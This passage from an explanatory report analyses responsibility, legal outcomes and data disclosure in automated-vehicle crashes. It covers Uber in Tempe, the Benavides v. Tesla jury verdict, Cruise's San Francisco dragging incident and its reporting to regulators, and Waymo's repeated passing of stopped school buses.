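Companies that still need a supervisor can make the job easier. At first Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. In autumn 2017 it gave both tasks to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. After the crash it brought back the second person, installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds, and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. The NTSB thought these changes began to address the problem, but they do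 not remove it, because two people can also become bored.

### The causes and the penalties

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little about their complacency, and it attributed all three failings to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department.

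Uber's test division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in that field. The company had cameras that could show whether drivers were watching the road, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers using their phones, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked a recording of Vasquez before the crash.

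Arizona did not require an application or safety plan from companies that tested with a person in the car. The state therefore relied on safety drivers instead of official review, but nobody in government checked whether the drivers were doing their job.

Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, according to *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023), a working paper from the University of York. Uber settled with Herzberg's family out of court without admitting liability. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried a minimum of one year in prison, according to KTNV's *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour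 if she completed probation.

Uber did face other consequences. Arizona's governor suspended its testing eight days after the crash, and the company closed its Tempe operation that May. When it resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December, it kept to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can similarly protect the technology and its reputation by absorbing the moral and legal blame, despite having had only limited control over what happened. She calls this a moral crumple zone.

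Her clearest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the readings the operators relied on were misleading. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, widely reported accidents, when people look for an explanation before investigators have one. The Therac-25 accidents of the 1980s did not create a moral crumple zone. The radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose, so the technicians could not have known. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, inquiries had already placed the fault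 with the manufacturer.

After the Tempe crash, news programmes repeatedly showed the video of Vasquez looking down, and the city's police chief soon told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault. Before the NTSB finished its investigation and before the plea, Elish questioned whether anyone should have been given a job that required a passive observer to intervene suddenly.

The case for holding Vasquez responsible is nevertheless strong. The brakes and steering worked, she had been trained to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, and she had time to act. She had much better information available than the operators at Three Mile Island, because she only had to look through the windscreen. Uber's training also covered its ban on phones, and she was unaware of Herzberg because she was looking at one. Her conduct therefore meets even Zimmerman's strict test for blameworthy ignorance.

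Complacency only partly excuses the safety driver. It explains why attention drifts during a dull task, but her phone was streaming the show before the car reached the public road that night. Her many safe trips may have made streaming seem harmless, but she still chose to do it. If she had been watching the road and had missed Herzberg after 19 monotonous minutes, blaming her would be much harder to justify.

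So the idea fits the outcome better than it fits Vasquez's conduct. She deserved blame, but her guilt does not reduce Uber's. The company knew that drivers broke the phone rule, removed the colleague who might have stopped her, and left the recordings largely unwatched. An attentive driver would probably have prevented the death, and Uber might have prevented it by checking its drivers or keeping a second person in the car. There were people to blame, so this is not a responsibility gap. The difficulty was that only one of them was criminally punished.

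### Mapping who was responsible for what

Ryan and colleagues offer a way to record such a case without blaming a single culprit. Each entry in their model has the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O", where an occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. The model also specifies the kind of responsibility. Role responsibility covers the tasks that come with a position, and causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome. Legal and moral responsibility are two further kinds.

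Two diagrams represent the Tempe case. The first links each actor to its tasks before the crash, such as Uber's risk analysis, the automated system's collision warning and the driver's monitoring of the road. The second also labels what went wrong with each task, using words such as "late" or "insufficient". Its links show inadequate risk analysis at Uber leading to a system that warned too late, which left more of the risk with the driver. The automated system has causal responsibility for the late warning but no moral or legal responsibility, because it is neither a moral agent nor a legal person.

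The paper also lists the NTSB's findings with the duties and legal outcomes attached to them. The main entries are these:

| Finding | Actor | Legal duty identified | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver did not watch the road | Safety driver | Yes | Guilty plea to endangerment |
| Little monitoring of drivers' attention | Uber | None | Not tested |
| Limited risk analysis | Uber | None known | Not tested |
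| Volvo's automatic brake switched off | Uber | None known | Not tested |
| Poor safety culture | Uber | None known | Not tested |
| Weak oversight of automated vehicles | Regulators and lawmakers | Not available | None |

Ryan and colleagues count every one of these failings as a cause of the crash. The column of legal duties suggests why the penalty fell on the driver. She had a recognised legal duty to watch the road, whereas most of Uber's failings were departures from good engineering practice that Ryan and colleagues could not tie to a specific legal duty. Because of the settlement, no court examined whether Uber was liable in civil law, which they regard as a missed opportunity.

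Some of their judgements are debatable. They hold Uber morally responsible for its poor safety culture but only causally responsible for its poor risk analysis, because staff may have been under heavy pressure to deliver. That pressure could excuse an individual engineer, but it is a weak excuse for Uber, since a company has considerable control over the pressure on its own staff. The model has to treat Uber as one actor because public documents do not identify who made each decision, so it cannot be used to determine which managers were to blame. It also does not weight the causes, whereas a civil jury may have to divide fault in percentages.

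Ryan and colleagues built this map from the NTSB's findings, so it could not reveal a cause that investigators had missed. They intend the method mainly for use before an accident, when a team would go through each task and ask what happens if someone does it late, badly or not at all. At Uber, the team could have started with the task of reviewing recordings from the driver-facing cameras, which no one was assigned to do regularly.

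## Benavides v. Tesla, and how a jury divided the fault

No court examined Uber's part in the Tempe crash, but in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent at fault for a fatal crash in which a customer was driving with Autopilot on. According to Insurance Journal, this was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot. Autopilot is driver assistance (SAE level 2), so the driver must supervise it throughout.

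### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his three-month-old Model S near Key Largo, Florida. The rural two-lane road was mostly unlit and ended at a T-intersection with a stop sign. McGee dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it. The car ran the stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died. Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, survived with serious injuries.

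Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the undisputed facts in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Autopilot combined Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane, with a cruise control that kept its distance from the car ahead. Away from highways, the cruise control limited the car to 45 mph. McGee overrode that limit by pressing the accelerator, and the car kept steering itself. Sixty-six seconds before impact, the dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator.

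The driver never pressed the accelerator more than 20 percent of the way, and both sides agreed that Autopilot stayed on to some degree. They disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator disabled automatic emergency braking, a separate feature that could work at up to 90 mph. By contrast, in a later fatal crash in Texas, the NTSB found that a driver who pushed the accelerator all the way down "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

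The car's software detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but the car neither braked nor warned McGee about them. Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before impact with a visual alert, which McGee was unlikely to see because he was looking at the floor. He told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He later agreed that an attentive driver could have seen the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance he would have covered in 11 seconds at his speed.

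### Whether the design was defective

Before trial, Bloom dismissed two of the four claims that Angulo and Benavides Leon's family had made against Tesla, for a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation. She left defective design and failure to warn for the jury. Both were strict liability claims, so the plaintiffs had to prove that the product was defective and that the defect helped cause the injuries, but not that Tesla had been careless. McGee's carelessness did not rule out Tesla's liability, because an injury can have more than one cause. Stempel (2025) reported in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that Bloom gave weight to McGee's testimony that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

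Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, sets them out. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Both tests apply the state of the art at the time of manufacture, so a jury should not judge a 2019 car by 2025 standards.

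The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had a geofence, a software limit on where drivers can turn on Autopilot. Tesla's own manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could use it on Card Sound Road. After an earlier fatal Autopilot crash, the NTSB had recommended that manufacturers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for, but Tesla did not respond. Tesla (2025) replied to the plaintiffs' argument in its post-trial motion that, of the more than 70 models offering driver assistance in 2019, only the Cadillac CT6 had a geofence. That car let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which Autopilot did not.

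Tesla also argued that a map-based limit had little use in a system that followed lane markings by camera. But the 45 mph limit shows that the software already treated Card Sound Road differently from a highway, so Tesla could presumably have used the same distinction to block Autosteer there. It is harder to show that a geofence would have saved Benavides Leon. The plaintiffs' experts accepted that it would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot.

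The evidence about driver monitoring was more damaging to Tesla. Autopilot checked for hands on the steering wheel and locked out drivers who ignored its warnings. Tesla called each lockout a "strikeout", and McGee had 23 in three months. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed Autopilot. On the final trip, he had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla had recorded this misuse without significantly restricting his access, much as Uber had recordings of its safety drivers that supervisors rarely watched.

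Tesla answered that only four cars in 2019 had a camera that monitored the driver, and that its sensors had detected McGee's hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. The second point helps the plaintiffs at least as much as Tesla, because if the sensors registered a driver as engaged while he searched the floor, they were not measuring attention. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, thought the changes Tesla made in a later recall would "probably" have prevented the crash, because McGee would probably have lost access to Autopilot by that day. But she conceded she could not know whether he would have been using his phone in a car without Autopilot.

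Tesla's defence was strongest on emergency braking. It said that carmakers in 2019 designed these systems to brake for the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, whereas the Tahoe was side-on and off the road. According to Tesla, the software detected the Tahoe only in "shadow mode", which gathers data for future features and is not connected to the brakes. Braking for objects outside the lane would also have caused more false alarms, the same concern that led Uber to delay its emergency braking. Tesla tested top-rated 2019 cars and reported that none could have avoided the crash. Before trial, the plaintiffs' engineering expert, Alan Moore, had not firmly concluded that the emergency brake should have activated. A warning sound would have been easier to justify than braking because a false chime does not cause a rear-end collision, though drivers may learn to ignore a chime that sounds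 too often.

### Warnings and advertising

The failure-to-warn claim was weaker. According to Tesla's account of the trial, McGee admitted he had never read the manual, and Florida courts have held that an inadequate warning cannot cause an injury if the person did not read it. Bloom let the claim proceed partly because drivers might struggle to find Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen, Stempel reported. McGee had not read the paper manuals for his other cars either. He could have heard an alarm without reading a manual, but Tesla counted only one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds, and none concerned the obstacles ahead.

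The plaintiffs also used Tesla's publicity as evidence of what buyers expected. Tesla said in one commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Elon Musk, its chief executive, said in 2016 that the radar would detect large or dense objects and trigger braking, even for "an alien spaceship". There was no evidence that McGee had seen or heard any of this, although he had probably watched videos about the car online. What McGee himself saw or heard matters less under the consumer-expectations test, which concerns the ordinary buyer.

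Tesla replied that Musk's boldest statements were about future cars and that he had cautioned that Autopilot did not account for stop signs. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the court criticised the plaintiffs for taking Musk's statements out of context. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7 percent) thought the car could drive itself, which suggests that confusion was real but uncommon. McGee knew that stopping at signs was his job, but he thought the car would not hit a parked vehicle.

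### The arithmetic of the verdict

The jury first decided how much money would compensate the plaintiffs, then divided responsibility for the crash between McGee and Tesla.

| Award (millions of dollars) | Full amount | McGee's 67% | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | 59.00 | 39.53 | 19.47 |
| Angulo | 70.00 | 46.90 | 23.10 |
| Compensatory total | 129.00 | 86.43 | 42.57 |
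| Punitive damages | 200.00 | – | 200.00 |
| Tesla's total | – | – | 242.57 |

This division is called comparative fault. Each party is responsible only for its own percentage of the harm, so Tesla does not have to pay McGee's $86.43 million share. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately and was not a defendant at the trial, but the jury still had to assign him a percentage so that Tesla would not pay for his driving as well as its own design.

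The percentages divide the compensatory damages and must add up to 100, so assigning more fault to the driver means assigning less to the manufacturer. Moral blame does not work that way, since McGee's recklessness would not make a bad monitoring system any better. No formula produced the 33 percent figure, and another jury could reasonably have chosen 15 or 50.

Punitive damages are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, so the jury does not reduce them by the driver's share of fault. They also require much stronger proof. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for limits on such awards, explains that Florida demands "clear and convincing evidence" of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In a negligence case, the conduct must be comparable to criminal manslaughter. Strict liability requires no fault, so a jury can properly find a product defective and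 still have no grounds to punish its maker.

According to Electrek (2026), Tesla rejected an offer before the trial to settle for $60 million, about a quarter of what the jury awarded. The plaintiffs said they had turned down "a lot of money" from Tesla because they wanted the public to know what had happened to the car's data.

### The missing crash data

Within moments of the crash, the car sent Tesla's servers a "collision snapshot", a record of what its cameras had detected. It then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. For years Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the snapshot. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes how the plaintiffs recovered it.

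About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's Autopilot computer and media unit to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data for him but said it was corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that statement after finding evidence against it. Switching the computer on could have started a software update and overwritten the record. In 2024 the plaintiffs got both units back from the police and hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had long experience with damaged Teslas. Working from a forensic copy, he found the data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

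A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy in its central database, but Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its servers all along. Its lawyer called the company "clumsy" and denied any impropriety. Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving it.

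The recovered data showed that the software had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at 116 feet, while planning a path through the Tahoe. A car travelling at 62 mph covers 170 feet in less than two seconds and needs roughly that distance to stop, so immediate hard braking might not have prevented the collision but would have made it much less severe. Tesla argued that the video proved McGee could have reacted if he had been watching, while the plaintiffs argued that it proved the car could have warned him.

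### What crash recorders store

Most new cars have an event data recorder, usually in the unit that controls the airbags. It saves speed, accelerator and brake use, seat belt status and the force of the impact. US rules long required only five seconds of data before a crash, but a rule issued in December 2024 extends this to 20 seconds for future cars. In McGee's case, such a record would show a pressed accelerator and no braking. Because it includes what the driver did with the controls but not what the sensors detected, it is much better evidence of the driver's mistakes than of the software's.

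Cars with an automated driving system may need a second recorder. In countries that apply it, UN Regulation No. 157 requires cars with level 3 lane keeping to log when the system switched on or off, asked the human to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre. The log can establish whether the human or the system was driving, but it does not have to include camera images, object classifications or the alternatives the software evaluated. The regulation does not apply to driver assistance such as Autopilot.

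Tesla's snapshot was much more detailed than either kind of record, but it still did not explain the car's behaviour. The data showed that Autopilot had shut off, but not why. The detections alone did not show why the car gave no warning. Tesla's explanation, that shadow mode was not connected to the brakes, depended on knowledge of the design. An outsider therefore needed both the record and its engineers' knowledge, and Tesla controlled access to both.

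Accident investigators had faced the same obstacle after a fatal Model X crash in California. Fortune (2018) reported that the car stored its data in a format only Tesla could read, and contrasted this with aircraft recorders. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

### The appeal

In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the jury's findings, Insurance Journal reported. Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858). No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

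On liability, Tesla maintains that McGee was the sole cause and that no car of 2019 would have prevented the crash. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that if a company that offers one new safety feature becomes liable for leaving out others, it may offer none. This would be a serious problem if juries treated every missing feature as a defect, but the plaintiffs also criticised the design of the feature Tesla did sell, including where drivers could use it and how easily they could get round its lockout. An appeals court must also read the evidence in the light most favourable to the side that won. The jury heard that McGee was reckless and gave him two-thirds of the fault. His strikeouts are also evidence that Tesla could have foreseen this kind of misuse.

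The jury considered several theories of defect as well as the failure to warn, and its verdict does not show which it accepted. Tesla also argues that it must therefore get a new trial if even one of these claims lacked sufficient evidence, regardless of who was right about the design. If the court agrees, the weak failure-to-warn claim could undo a verdict that the monitoring evidence might have supported by itself.

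The punitive award looks more vulnerable. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, noting that the features were "state-of-the-art" and met industry standards. The plaintiffs can answer that Tesla knew of the NTSB's recommendation and had McGee's strikeouts on record. That is good evidence that the risk was foreseeable, but it falls far short of showing the culpability required for manslaughter.

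Bloom ruled that Tesla's handling of the data could not justify punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. Cummings then told the press that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. Her remark fits the confusion that Tesla says the closing argument caused, but it is not evidence of what the jurors thought.

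Even if the judges allow some punitive damages, they may reduce the amount. Tesla argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages it owes, which would make the cap $127.7 million. If the cap were based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages instead, it would be $387 million, and the punitive award would be below it. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages in this case to the amount of compensatory damages Tesla owes. That would cut the punitive award to about $42.6 million and Tesla's total to about $85 million.

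## Cruise in San Francisco, and what a company must tell investigators

In the Benavides case, Tesla held data that the plaintiffs needed. Regulators in San Francisco similarly depended on Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), for data about a crash on 2 October 2023. A Cruise robotaxi with nobody inside ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet.

Much of what outsiders know comes from two investigations that Cruise (2024) commissioned and published. The engineering firm Exponent examined the car's behaviour, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told officials.

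### Two collisions

At about 9:29 pm, the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove towards the crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman entered the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, throwing her into the Cruise car's path, and then fled.

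| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is 21.5 feet from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops, with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

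Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had commanded braking no later than 0.78 seconds before impact. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, concludes from this that the first impact was avoidable. That deadline left the car no time to recognise her after she landed. But its camera had recorded the Nissan hitting her two seconds before she landed, and braking then would have been early enough. Exponent nevertheless writes that a collision might have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which is hard to reconcile with its own figure. Its estimate for human drivers is more convincing. Drivers typically need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and would have needed about another second to stop, so most would probably have hit her too.

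The software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman indicated that they would collide. But it checked only whether either of them would enter the car's path, and did not account for what would happen if they hit each other. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, also criticises the car for speeding up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to react to anything unexpected.

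### Why the car moved again

After an impact, Cruise's software estimated how severe the collision was and chose a way of stopping to match. It used the object's last tracked position to work out which side of the car had been hit. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its body hid most of her from the lidar sensors, which could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, which it treated as less severe than a frontal one. It chose to pull over to the outermost lane when it should have made an emergency stop.

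The car was already in the outermost lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on its map, so the software did not classify the spot as a suitable place to stop. Without the map error, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite misjudging the impact.

Better recognition of pedestrians would not have prevented this, because after a collision the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as if it might be a person. Losing track of what she was therefore made no difference, whereas in Tempe the changing labels were central to the failure. Exponent found no broken sensor and no software fault in either stage of the San Francisco crash. The system worked as built, but its designers had not planned for a person under the car.

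A camera on the car's left side showed the woman's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them without identifying them. The car finally stopped because her body resisted its movement, causing a mismatch between its wheel speeds that the software classified as a vehicle fault. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet in search of a place to pull over.

### When leaving the lane is dangerous

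The car pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. California defines it as a "low-risk operating condition" that the vehicle resorts to when its automated system fails or a human does not take over when asked. Koopman points out that the name implies more safety than the definition requires. A car can meet the definition by stopping somewhere stable, even if getting there is the most dangerous thing it could do.

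Leaving the lane makes sense because a stationary car can be hit from behind or block an ambulance. Cruise had also been publicly criticized because its stranded cars obstructed traffic and emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that this may have influenced the design. But the rule is safe only if the space around and under the car is clear, and a collision is strong evidence that it may not be.

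Waiting for a minute on a city street with a 25 mph limit usually causes a delay and a small risk of another collision, whereas driving off with someone underneath causes terrible injuries. The car should therefore stay still if there is even a modest chance that a person is there. On a motorway at night, however, a car stopped in a fast lane may itself cause a fatal crash. A rule of "never move after an impact" would be safer than Cruise's rule in a city, but it would not be safe everywhere.

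Koopman proposes that a car should stay still after a collision until it has accounted for every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath, and that it should wait briefly for remote assistance. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected within about five seconds, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving. One staff member later described seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Waiting would have helped only if staff had known to check the side camera and had the authority to keep the car still.

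### What Cruise knew and what it told officials

Some of Cruise's contractors knew about the dragging that night. One at the scene found blood and skin two or three car lengths behind the car. At 3:45 am an engineer posted in an internal channel with 77 employees that the car had moved with the woman apparently underneath. More than 100 employees had heard about it by the end of two meetings that began at 6:00 and 6:45 am, before the company briefed any regulator.

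Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and answer questions, which staff described as letting "the video speak for itself". Quinn Emanuel reconstructed what each of three agencies learned: the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety for the federal government; the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars; and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides.

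| Body | First briefing, 3 October | Later disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video froze or stopped early, and Cruise did not mention the dragging | Full video that afternoon; first written account on 2 November, in a recall report |
| DMV | Most Cruise staff recalled playing the full video, with glitches; the DMV said the footage ended at the first stop. Cruise did not mention the dragging | Full video on 13 October |
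| City police, fire and transport agencies | The full video played clearly, and officials asked why the car had moved | – |
| CPUC | A phone call in which Cruise did not mention the dragging; the two sides dispute whether it offered the video | Full video on 19 October, with a text that mentioned pulling over but not dragging |

During the NHTSA meeting, someone remarked that nobody should move a car while a pedestrian is trapped under it. Participants disagree about whether an official or a Cruise engineer said it first. The remark was probably about the rescue, but nobody from Cruise added that the car had already moved with the pedestrian under it. Two Cruise employees recalled the engineer saying at the DMV meeting that the car had gone to a "minimal risk condition". An expert could infer from the phrase that the car had pulled over, but not that it had dragged someone.

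NHTSA also required a written description of events before, during and after the crash. A paralegal drafted the first report. He said he had not known about the dragging, and senior staff approved a version that left it out. The second report, a week later, stated that there were no updates.

Cruise was less open with the press. Its staff showed reporters a clip that ended before the robotaxi hit the woman, and said the car "came to a complete stop immediately". They kept doing this into the afternoon of 3 October, hours after senior leaders had learned otherwise and decided not to correct the company's statement. Cruise wanted to rebut early news reports that blamed it and left out the Nissan.

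Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. The best support for this conclusion is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and showed it to city officials, who could easily have told the DMV. The DMV did first learn of the dragging from another agency.

Other evidence points the other way. Before the NHTSA meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the movement the "biggest issue", yet no one raised it there. Employees later recalled a colleague saying after the DMV meeting that "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel was also working for Cruise and GM, and it did not interview any regulators. Its finding makes a planned cover-up less likely, but does not excuse staff who saw that officials had missed the most important fact and did not tell them.

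### The penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 on the grounds that the cars' behaviour endangered the public and that Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement. Cruise then stopped driverless operations in all its markets and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA records the defect as an attempt to pull over when the car should have stayed still. The chief executive resigned, and in December the company cut 24 percent of its workforce.

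The fines came later:

| Date | Authority | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | CPUC | $112,500 |
| 30 September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million |
| 14 November 2024 | Federal prosecutors in San Francisco | $500,000 |

Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise had first offered the CPUC $75,000 when it faced a possible fine of $1.5 million. In the federal criminal case, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation. Prosecutors agreed to defer the charge if the company cooperated and improved its compliance. The admission goes considerably further than Quinn Emanuel's finding ten months earlier.

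On 10 December 2024, GM announced it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. The crash was therefore not the only cause, but it had kept Cruise's driverless service off the road while rivals grew. The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for GM. Losing the permits was a much heavier penalty, and the DMV could impose it within weeks.

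### The federal duty to report crashes

NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, required the written reports that Cruise got wrong. It applies to manufacturers and operators that the agency names, and covers both automated driving systems and level 2 driver assistance. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the car touched nothing, as long as the car allegedly contributed to the crash. The version in force in October 2023, NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), required Cruise to file a report within one day and updates after 10 and 30 days.

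NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed these duties from 16 June 2025. A company now has five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle has to be towed. Less serious crashes of automated driving systems go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Companies need to update a report only when they learn something materially new. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

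Some had speculated that the new administration would repeal the order, according to *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a commentary by the law firm Sidley. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published in May, NHTSA kept the 2025 version unchanged and said it planned to make it a permanent regulation. It declined to add near misses because of the burden on companies.

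Five days give a company time to check its facts, but Cruise did not need more time, as its engineers had worked out what happened before the first report was due. The longer deadline could matter more when a company volunteers nothing, because regulators may then start investigating several days later.

### What companies may keep confidential

NHTSA publishes most of what companies report, reasoning that similar facts are already widely available from police and in its own crash databases. With the agency's approval, a company may keep three items confidential: the name or version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the written narrative.

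The software version, the design domain and the narrative are some of the most useful items for an outsider. The version can show whether crashes in different cities involve the same software, and the design domain shows whether the car was somewhere it was meant to work. In the Cruise case, only the narrative could have shown whether the car stopped after hitting the pedestrian or drove on.

Companies have reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of sensors and software could help competitors who did not pay to develop them. Staff may write less candidly if they expect a plaintiff's lawyer to read their work. Crash counts can mislead readers who do not know how far each fleet has driven, and NHTSA itself describes the order as an early-warning mechanism. Victims' privacy is a good reason not to broadcast video of their injuries, but it does not justify omitting the cause of those injuries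 from a written account.

Publication allows people with no stake in the company to check its account. Koopman used the published investigations to question Quinn Emanuel's emphasis on the Nissan and to draw lessons for other companies whose cars might pull over after a collision. Companies can also misclassify the data they report. NHTSA found that some had reported driver assistance as automated driving, and the reverse.

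Companies have a stronger case for keeping source code and detailed sensor designs secret than for withholding what a car did and the rule it was following. To protect business information, Cruise blacked out much of Exponent's report, including most of the section on where its cars were allowed to pull over. A competitor would gain little commercial advantage from those criteria, but could use them to check whether its own cars would make the same mistake.

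## Waymo and the school buses, an error shared by a whole fleet

Unlike the San Francisco crash, which involved one Cruise car on one night, Waymo's trouble with school buses involved many cars making the same illegal manoeuvre over months, in at least two cities, without hitting anyone. When a US school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign. In every state, traffic in both directions must then stop on a two-lane road without a median. Human drivers often ignore this rule. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million violations a year.

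### The fix and the violations that followed

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side. The federal duty to report crashes doesn't cover near misses, and NHTSA learned of this one from the media. In the file that opened its investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars covered about two million miles a week, so similar incidents had probably happened before.

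Austin's school district had recorded many of them. It has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the software release in which it later finds a fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 5 November | Waymo starts installing a fix and tells the Austin district that updates are in place |
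| 17 November | Waymo finishes installing the fix |
| 20 November | The district counts 19 violations and demands that Waymo stop driving at school bus hours |
| 10 December | Waymo files recall 25E084, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 11 December to 14 January 2026 | Waymo cars pass stopped buses in Austin at least five more times |
| 23 January | The NTSB opens its own investigation |
| 25 March | Another Waymo car passes a stopped bus in Austin |
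| 6 November | NHTSA opens recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles |

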